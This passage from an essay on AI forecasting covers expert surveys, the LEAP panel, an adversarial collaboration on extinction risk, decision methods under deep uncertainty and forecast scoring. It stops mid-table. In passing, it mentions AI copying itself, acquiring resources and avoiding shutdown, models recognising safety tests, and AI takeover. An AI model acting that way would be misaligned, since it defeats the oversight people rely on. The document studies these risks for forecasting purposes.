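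A big surprise should therefore lower confidence in the model as well as change its inputs. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the model's structure was roughly right and gave 20% to some other account of how AI speeds up research. If the new observation had a 4% chance under the model and a 30% chance under the alternative, Bayes' rule lowers confidence in the model to 0.032/(0.032 + 0.06), or about 35%. Filtering leaves out this step because it assumes that one of the simulations is right. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in both the model's structure and its inputs, but reached no firm conclusion about where it had gone wrong.

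The observed 1.7 could also be wrong, since it depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. If Tadepalli is right that the share is much smaller, the August model was less wrong than it seems, and most of the discarded simulations should be restored. A forecaster who thinks both explanations are equally likely could average the two forecasts. If the filtered model gave a 90% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and the old one gave 30%, the average would be 60%.

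Even with the right structure and accurate data, the date would remain uncertain, because small differences in how fast growth accelerates greatly change when it reaches a given level. Mowshowitz uses this point to explain why AI developers and governments should prepare both for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and for the possibility that none appears by then. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 even though nobody had slowed down.

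## Surveys and panels of experts

Trend models such as the AI Futures Project's rest on the judgment of a few people who work closely together. Survey researchers instead ask hundreds or thousands of people for their guesses and summarize them as a date or a probability. The result depends on whom they invite, who replies, how they word the question and how they combine the answers.

### The people who answer

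AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the first two rounds, it invited authors from leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added four venues and wrote to about 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 answered.

That is a response rate of about 15%, which is low but not unusual. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. Another large survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4%.

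The other 85% may think differently, since people alarmed by AI may be more willing to spend fifteen minutes answering questions about it. To limit this bias, AI Impacts offered to pay participants and did not mention risk in the invitation, which described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when extinction came up. The best check is that researchers who had given little thought to smarter-than-human machines put the risk of extinction or something similar at a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, so alarmed volunteers evidently did not produce that figure.

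Smaller biases remain. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia also replied less often and expected human-level AI earlier than others did.

### How the date moved

The main question is when machines, without human help, could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts calls this high-level machine intelligence. Respondents have to assume that science continues without serious disruption. The table shows when the pooled answers reached a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence.

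| Round | Researchers who answered | Year with a 50% chance | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

The forecast date hardly moved in six years, then came 13 years closer in just over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two rounds sampled slightly different populations because the later one included the four extra venues.

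The newest round, from 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Even these researchers answered before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 existed.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) got the 2023 survey's date of 2047 by pooling 1,714 answers, so no single researcher need have given that date. Each respondent gives three points, for example a 10% chance within 8 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points and then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps take judgment. Three points don't determine the rest of a person's curve, so much of it depends on the shape the analyst chooses.

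Averaging forecasts can also give a different date from the one the middle respondent would choose. Suppose three researchers put the chance of reaching a milestone by 2050 at 95%, 40% and 30%. The average is 55%, so the combined forecast passes 50% before 2050, even though two of the three researchers think the milestone will probably come after 2050.

### Years or probabilities, tasks or occupations

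AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a question. If the versions get different answers, the wording is almost certainly the reason, because the groups are otherwise alike.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two ways of asking about timing. Under "fixed probabilities", respondents say how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. Under "fixed years", they say how likely the milestone is within a given number of years, such as 20. People asked for probabilities imply later dates than people asked for years, although someone with a settled forecast would describe the same curve either way. One possible reason is that the wording "how many years until" implies that the milestone will come. AI Impacts pools both groups, so its published date falls between theirs.

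The other effect, which is much larger, comes from asking some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asking others the same about every occupation. The AI Futures Project quotes both dates from the 2023 survey, 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the occupations date should be no later than the tasks date, but it was 69 years later. In 2022 the gap was 104 years, with dates of 2060 and 2164.

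Nobody has established why experts give later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks. They may imagine software when they read "task" and robots doing physical jobs such as plumbing when they read "occupation". Or they may be predicting when employers would replace their staff, although the question asks only whether machines could do the work. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, admitted that a headline date without the occupations answers was biased. Quoting only 2047 leaves out the later answer to nearly the same question.

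The direction of change is more reliable than either date. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. The wording of each question stayed the same, so a change in wording cannot explain the shift.

Survey answers about catastrophe can also be inconsistent. In 2023, researchers gave a median 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another random group gave 10% when asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control AI. That is a special case of the first event, so it can't be more likely.

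In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far bigger effect. They gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimated chance of extinction was almost a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that only one study has found this, and that somebody who meant one in a million would round it to 0% or 1% rather than 5%. This is a fair defence of the 5% as a report of what researchers believe, but it doesn't show whether they have good grounds for believing it.

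### Expertise in AI and skill at forecasting

Being good at training neural networks does not necessarily make a researcher good at predicting where the field will be in thirty years. Only about 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace herself calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

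Some researchers also object to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who regretted taking part because the survey invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without giving a mechanism. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that some questions assume that AI able to do every task will eventually be built, which not every researcher accepts.

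Grace answers that people used to say nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey showed this was false. That was a claim about opinion, and asking thousands of researchers is the right way to test it. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* adds that a low response rate distorts comparisons between questions less than it distorts the absolute numbers. This seems right for, say, which of two jobs people expect machines to do first. But a comparison is still unreliable if people read the two questions differently, as they apparently did with tasks and occupations.

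To learn whether respondents forecast well, researchers have to ask them about things that will happen soon, and keep score.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, who is known for his work on forecasting tournaments. It surveys the same panel every month and plans to continue through 2028. Many of the questions have answers that anyone will be able to check within a few years, and panellists write down their reasons.

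*Introducing LEAP* gives the membership:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 |
| People in the AI industry | 76 |
| Economists | 68 |
| People in AI policy and think tanks | 119 |
| Superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments | 60 |
| Members of the US public | about 1,400 |

The institute chose LEAP's experts for their standing. Thirty of the 41 computer science professors work at top-20 institutions, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A LEAP median therefore reflects the views of a hand-picked group of prominent people. The AI Impacts survey is probably more representative of ordinary researchers, but the institute can follow LEAP's panelists over time and see whose forecasts were right.

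The experts also disagreed a great deal, which the medians do not show. In an early wave, panellists estimated what share of US sales of newly approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The top quarter of experts said at least 50% and the bottom quarter said 10% or less. These differences had little to do with profession, as economists, computer scientists, policy specialists and industry staff gave much the same range of answers.

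### The question that the institute misreported

The project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cancer cures by itself. An article on the news site Gizmodo, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, presented the figure as the chance experts gave that the technology leaders' predictions would come true.

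The institute had described a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario, and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. It had not asked how likely each scenario was. A reader named Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and titotal, a critic of the *AI 2027* model, worked out how it affected the result.

An expected share of votes differs from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, two experts with quite different beliefs could both have answered 23%. Suppose the first thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. The second gives it only a 10% chance, but expects 95% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The second expert's expected share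 is also 23% (0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15%).

The institute corrected the white paper and its introductory post, which now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design, arguing that people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast progress was, whereas the panel's vote will be a fact it can use for scoring. titotal accepted this but thought the institute should also have asked for the simple probability.

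Correcting the sentence did not fix the data. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question and given his own probability of rapid progress, and others probably did the same. The 23% therefore mixes two kinds of answer in unknown proportions. Bouchard also pointed out that the slow scenario was already ambitious, with household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030. Anyone who expected less still had to pick one of the three scenarios. The institute replied that its main findings had other support. That is reasonable, since this was one question out of 18, but it was also the one that came closest to asking whether AI would transform the world within five years.

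### What the panel expected in spring 2026

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, with 2025 performance as the standard. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

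This question was also about the panel's future verdict, but it called for a probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The year 2050 is easy to misquote because it assumes that the panel will agree on an AGI this century. The median expert gave a 20% chance that it won't, so the median answers imply only about a 40% probability (0.8 × 0.5) of an agreed AGI by 2050.

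The panel's expectations of AI had risen since the previous summer. Panellists twice rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

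The institute compared the same people's answers, so a change in membership can't explain the rise. The shift was modest, with 15% of panellists going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one. The experts still thought electricity was the most likely comparison, but they gave a 35% chance to something at the level of agriculture or beyond.

AI advanced quickly during the survey, as the shorter-range questions show. Experts expected the best AI to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

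### AI research and catastrophe

Wave 4, in November and December 2025, covered AI's effect on AI research, mostly through outward signs such as test scores, hiring and investment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hardest problems on a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. This forecast was far too low. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, although that meant solving only five of the set's 15 problems, and a commenter noted that earlier models had together already solved three of them.

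In other answers from that wave, experts expected the industry to grow quickly and still look familiar. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity in 2030, up from 36 in 2024. The median expert also expected people with a year's experience or less to remain about 7% of new hires at big technology companies until 2040. Experts saw a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 three companies would each be worth at least $10 billion and have no more than five full-time employees.

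Unlike these questions, a separate pilot study asked directly whether research will speed itself up. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two years, measured by the pace of 2018–2024. The median was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. That would triple the old pace, while METR has since estimated about a doubling of the pace at Anthropic.

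In Wave 9, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel forecast harms from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert saw a 62% probability that AI will have caused an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%.

Panellists also gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. Strict wording makes it possible to score a question, but it sometimes excludes an event that most people would think relevant.

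The institute asked about global catastrophes, defined as events in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The table gives the median expert's probability that AI causes one.

| By the end of | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If AI progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The overall risk depends on how likely each kind of progress is. If we leave out the moderate scenario for simplicity, a 20% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 3.6% by 2100 (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%), and a 50% chance gives 6%. These weights are illustrative because the 2025 question about the three scenarios did not reliably measure the panel's own.

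The 10% also covers a narrower set of disasters than the extinction questions in AI Impacts' surveys, which include permanent disempowerment. If AI systems took control of the world but left nearly everyone alive, that would not count as a catastrophe in LEAP. It could still count as a takeover under Christiano's definition.

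## Why informed people disagree, and what makes the uncertainty deep

People who follow AI closely disagree by a factor of more than a hundred about the chance of disaster. One possible reason is that the two sides have never properly listened to each other. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 by paying 22 people with opposing views to argue for eight weeks.

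### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. As Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute chose eleven sceptics who, in an earlier tournament, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and had argued their case well. Nine of them were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the institute expected each to give more than 10%. It began its search for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

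The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays and could question AI risk specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

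| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap well. People in adversarial collaborations often keep their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, only about 34% reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, while 24% reported no shift and the rest said it was complicated.

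The participants also looked for cruxes, events by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, but would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would hardly change their forecast either way. For a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

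The low starting forecasts partly explain this. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Even open-minded people who are nearly certain have to expect to stay nearly certain.

The median participant on either side would not have changed their forecast on learning that AI had written hit apps by itself, or that US economic growth had averaged over 4% a year until 2030, though both are popular topics of argument. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research and war between major powers, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

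Both groups thought AI would probably become very powerful. The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance, and the median sceptic 90%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the sceptics in 2450. When the institute asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the median forecast was 40% among the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

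The institute picked these 22 people because they disagreed, so the study shows how long such a disagreement can last but not how common it is. The study also took place three years before the incidents of 2026. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, so the attack on Hugging Face might change some of their forecasts.

### Disagreement about AI or about its effects

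A larger study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), separates two questions that people often answer together: how fast AI will progress, and what a given amount of progress will do. Researchers from the institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030, with the rapid scenario defined as AI surpassing humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. They then forecast the US economy overall and under each scenario.

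Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. Their median forecast for US economic growth up to 2030 was 2.5% a year, rising to only 3.3% if AI progress was rapid.

Two economists can disagree about growth for different reasons. Suppose both expect 4% growth with rapid AI progress and 2% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 60% chance and the other 10%. Their overall forecasts are 3.2% and 2.2%, and they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Now suppose both give rapid progress a 50% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 6% growth with it and the other 3%. Their overall forecasts are 4% and 2.5%, and they disagree only about how much rapid progress would raise growth.

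Karger and colleagues measured the total spread of the economists' forecasts as a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) and divided it into four parts. Two parts come from disagreement between economists, and two come from uncertainty within each economist's own forecast.

| Part of the variance | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
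| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Disagreement about effects at a given level of progress | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about AI progress | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about effects | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |

For growth to 2030, about 98% of the disagreement (16.1 out of 16.4) was about effects. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people who disagree about AI and growth mostly disagree about AI itself. In their written reasons, the economists emphasized slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips, which supports the new result.

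But the share for AI progress is tiny partly because these economists expect even rapid progress to have modest effects. If rapid progress adds only 0.8 percentage points to growth, the growth forecasts of an economist who gives it a 50% chance and one who gives it 10% will differ by about 0.3 points. The same disagreement about AI would produce a far larger gap among people who thought rapid progress would multiply growth tenfold. The result therefore describes mainstream economists well, but we can learn little from it about an argument between, say, Christiano and Narayanan.

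Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may leave out the most extreme views in the AI industry. They also note that two people could both imagine "rapid" progress but have different AI systems in mind, which the method would count as disagreement about effects. They think this happened too rarely to change the result. In a second survey, in February 2026, experts on the institute's LEAP panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the experts in this study had, yet their economic forecasts were much the same.

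Most of the variance in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. Even when they are told how good the AI will be, they do not know what it will do to the economy.

### Where the deep uncertainty comes from

Deep uncertainty is harder to remove than a disagreement about a number, such as how fast the time horizon doubles, because people also disagree about what the data mean. If they disagreed only about the number, more data would lead them to agree.

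Forecasters do not agree on a comparison class, the set of past cases they use as a starting point. The sceptics in the 2023 project started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. Both patterns are real, and no statistical test can show whether AI is more like a new technology or a new species.

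Informed people also disagree because they use different causal models. Karger and colleagues contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu's model, in which AI adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with models in which AI also does research and growth keeps accelerating. *Why They Disagree*, a study of debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. New data can settle a factual premise, but people need causal premises to interpret the data.

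Informed people can read the same report and disagree about what it is evidence for, as they did with METR's assessment of Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate until it produced superintelligence. Tadepalli thinks it is no evidence on whether automated research would lead to superintelligence.

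Companies keep some of the most useful evidence private. Anthropic redacted much of what had persuaded METR, and METR says some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they protect. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not part of that project, and she had not seen the unredacted version when she wrote about it. People who haven't seen the evidence have to decide how far to trust those who have.

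Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, differ from real work. Redwood Research estimates that AI's time horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on typical tasks inside AI companies. If the horizon doubles every four months, that gap equals about two years of progress. Even an honest report of real work can mislead. Tadepalli wrote an explanation of METR's report in eight hours instead of a full working week, a fivefold speed-up, but does not think the figure applies to the rest of the job.

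The outcome also depends on choices that people have not yet made. One concerned participant in the 2023 project lowered their forecast from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation and concluding that the US and the EU might well pass effective rules. Forecasting a catastrophe in 2040 also means forecasting many elections, laws and company decisions. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown do not resolve this uncertainty.

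Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. Another concerned participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because many leading figures in AI had signed a public warning about the danger. If enough people believe a warning and act on it, the disaster may not happen, and the warning will look wrong. A forecast can also make an event happen sooner, for example if a company hurries because it believes a rival is about to automate its research.

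Companies could reduce some of these problems by publishing more of their evidence, and researchers could reduce others by building tests that resemble real work. Agreeing on a comparison class or a causal model is harder, and people may not do so until AI has already done most of what they are arguing about.

### Small circles and one-way updates

Many of the best-known AI forecasters know one another and use one another's work. Greenblatt helped with the modelling in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on it. Tadepalli's first analysis also used Greenblatt's formula, and Tadepalli and Cotra relied on the same emoji polls of Anthropic staff. Kokotajlo had earlier adjusted one of his inputs out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt.

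Sharing work helps people catch mistakes, but it also makes their agreement less informative. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. All six forecasters in the AI Futures Project's November update expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, which is only a guess, their agreement would be as informative as that of 1.2 independent forecasters.

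The adversarial collaboration found direct signs of this influence. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters as a group would change their minds about AI risk. One of the most informative for the concerned group was whether respected alignment researchers would. The median concerned participant put the risk at 6% if those researchers changed their minds and 32% if they did not. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely to be reasonable inference than conformity, because a change of mind among people you trust suggests that they have learned something. But a group can hold on to a mistake for a long time if each member is waiting for the others to change their minds.

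People who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are more likely to work on AI safety, so most people in that field would be worried even if the arguments were weak. A poll of AI safety researchers is therefore poor evidence of how large the risk is.

Superforecasters are a selected group as well. They earned the title mostly by forecasting geopolitical questions, which in one large project stayed open for an average of 214 days. "Not much will change" is often a good answer over seven months, so people who do well on such questions may underestimate the chance of something unprecedented over several decades. Selection can explain why each group believes what it does, but the worried group could still be right.

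In November 2026, Tadepalli argued that people were changing their forecasts too quickly and in a "suspiciously asymmetric" way. Some people had written that METR's report made them feel physically ill, and Mowshowitz noted that it had moved many people towards earlier dates. Lifland and colleagues all moved their forecasts earlier too. Tadepalli thought that evidence of slower progress, such as Google DeepMind's success in catching up, deserved more weight.

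It is not suspicious for everyone to revise their forecasts in the same direction after one important report, because shared evidence should have that effect. Suppose a report is four times as likely to appear if automated research is near as if it is far off. By Bayes' rule, someone who thought there was a 10% chance that automated research was near should move to 31%, and someone who began at 50% should move to 80%. No one who accepts the ratio of four should move the other way.

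Robert Aumann proved a stronger result, which *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises. If rational people start with the same priors, and their current probabilities are common knowledge among them, those probabilities must be equal. The paper adds that identical priors are a doubtful assumption in practice. AI forecasters start from different comparison classes, so their probabilities can still differ widely after they see the same evidence. They may also disagree about the ratio, as Davidson and Tadepalli's reactions to METR's report show.

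A better test of bias is whether forecasts move predictably over time. A rational forecaster who expected their probability to rise would already have raised it. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025 and earlier in April, August and November 2026, so it has responded to news in both directions. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would match a quarter of the time. Three consecutive moves in the same direction are therefore weak evidence of bias, and they suggest the group reacted too slowly to faster progress, whereas Tadepalli thinks people reacted too much. It would be stronger evidence of bias if the same forecasters now ignored several signs of slower progress.

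### Planning without agreed probabilities

When experts cannot agree on probabilities, they can describe several futures and ask how well a plan would work in each. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, did this in 2026 with four scenarios for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The International AI Safety Report 2026 likewise says progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

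Such scenarios stop planners from preparing only for the future they consider most likely. This matters because people are often least certain about the futures that would do the most harm. In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists forecast the share of American adults who would be in the labour force in 2050 under rapid AI progress. The share was 62% at the start of 2026. Their combined forecast had a median of 55%, a 10th percentile of about 45% and a 90th percentile of about 65%. A government that planned only for the median could be badly unprepared. However, readers may treat four scenarios as equally likely, or choose a middle one because it feels safe.

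Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a more systematic method called robust decision making. Planners usually agree on probabilities before looking for the best plan. Lempert and colleagues instead start with a plan and use computers to test it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, including futures that follow different causal models. They find what the failures have in common, improve the plan and test it again. For AI, they might find that a plan to test every AI model before release fails mainly when models can recognise tests. A government could then add measures that do not depend on testing, such as better security.

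The invented example below compares three policies. The payoffs measure how good the outcome is for society, on an arbitrary scale.

| Policy | Payoff if AI progress is slow | Payoff if AI progress is rapid | Expected value at a 10% chance of rapid progress | Expected value at an 80% chance of rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 100 | 0 | 90 | 20 | 80 |
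| Prepare to slow AI down if necessary | 85 | 60 | 82.5 | 65 | 20 |
| Slow AI down now | 40 | 80 | 44 | 72 | 60 |

Expected value is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. By this rule, someone who gives rapid progress a 10% chance should favor carrying on as before, while someone who gives it an 80% chance should favor slowing AI down now. They will keep arguing about policy as long as they disagree about the probability.

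Regret is the difference between a policy's payoff and the best payoff available in the same future. If progress is rapid, carrying on as now gives 0 when slowing down would have given 80, so the regret is 80. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Here that policy is preparing, and finding it requires no probabilities.

But minimax regret can be unreasonable. Suppose someone proposes an immediate worldwide shutdown of AI, worth 200 if progress is rapid and −100 if it is slow. Preparing is worth only 60 if progress is rapid, so its largest regret rises to 140. Slowing down now has a largest regret of 120, so the rule switches from preparing to slowing down now, even though it would reject the shutdown itself, which has a largest regret of 200. The rule also gives a one-in-a-million future as much weight as a likely one, so a planner can change the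 answer by adding a sufficiently terrible scenario.

Lempert and colleagues compare plans by regret, but they don't have to follow the minimax rule. They can also calculate how likely a future would have to be for a different plan to become better. With the original three policies, preparing has the highest expected value when the chance of rapid progress is between 20% and 69%. Someone who puts that chance at 30% and someone who puts it at 60% can therefore support the same policy without settling their argument, as long as they agree on the payoffs. Someone who puts it at 10% would still prefer to carry on as now.

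## How past AI forecasts scored

Enough time has passed to check some AI forecasts against what happened. Most people expected AI to improve more slowly between 2022 and 2026 than it did. Superforecasters, despite their excellent records on other subjects, were further off than AI specialists.

### Scoring a probability

The writer Benjamin Todd once gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by December 2027. AI did so in September 2026, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, calls the estimate "woefully off". One miss proves little, because events with a 7% chance should happen 7% of the time. Researchers therefore give each forecast a penalty and average the penalties over many questions. The two usual penalties are:

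Brier score = (p − o)²

log loss = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better on both measures. Todd's 7% gets a Brier score of (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86, and a log loss of −ln(0.07), or about 2.66. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25 and 0.69.

Under both rules, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. If Todd believed 7%, Todd's expected Brier score was 0.065 for saying 7%, 0.07 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%.

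The Brier score and log loss differ most for extreme forecasts. If Todd had said 0.1% instead of 7%, his Brier score would have risen only from 0.86 to just under 1, but his log loss from 2.66 to 6.91. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens has an infinite log loss. The choice of rule therefore matters a lot for people who give tiny probabilities to disasters.

A good score requires two skills. The first is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often events happen, so events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. The second is telling likely events from unlikely ones, and a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without it. Suppose that half of 100 events will happen. A forecaster sorts them into 50 likely and 50 unlikely events, and 40 of the likely events and 10 of the unlikely ones happen. The table shows the average penalties for three ways of answering.

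| Answers | Calibrated | Separates likely from unlikely | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 80% for likely events, 20% for unlikely ones | Yes | Yes | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 99% for likely events, 1% for unlikely ones | No | Yes | 0.20 | 0.93 |

The overconfident forecaster sorts the events just as well as the one who says 80% and 20%. The overconfident forecasts score better than saying 50% every time under the Brier score, but worse under log loss.

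### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The sceptics in the 2023 debate came from this tournament. Participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the first accuracy results that September.

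Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate overall. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

Both groups were too cautious about AI, the superforecasters much more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

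| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
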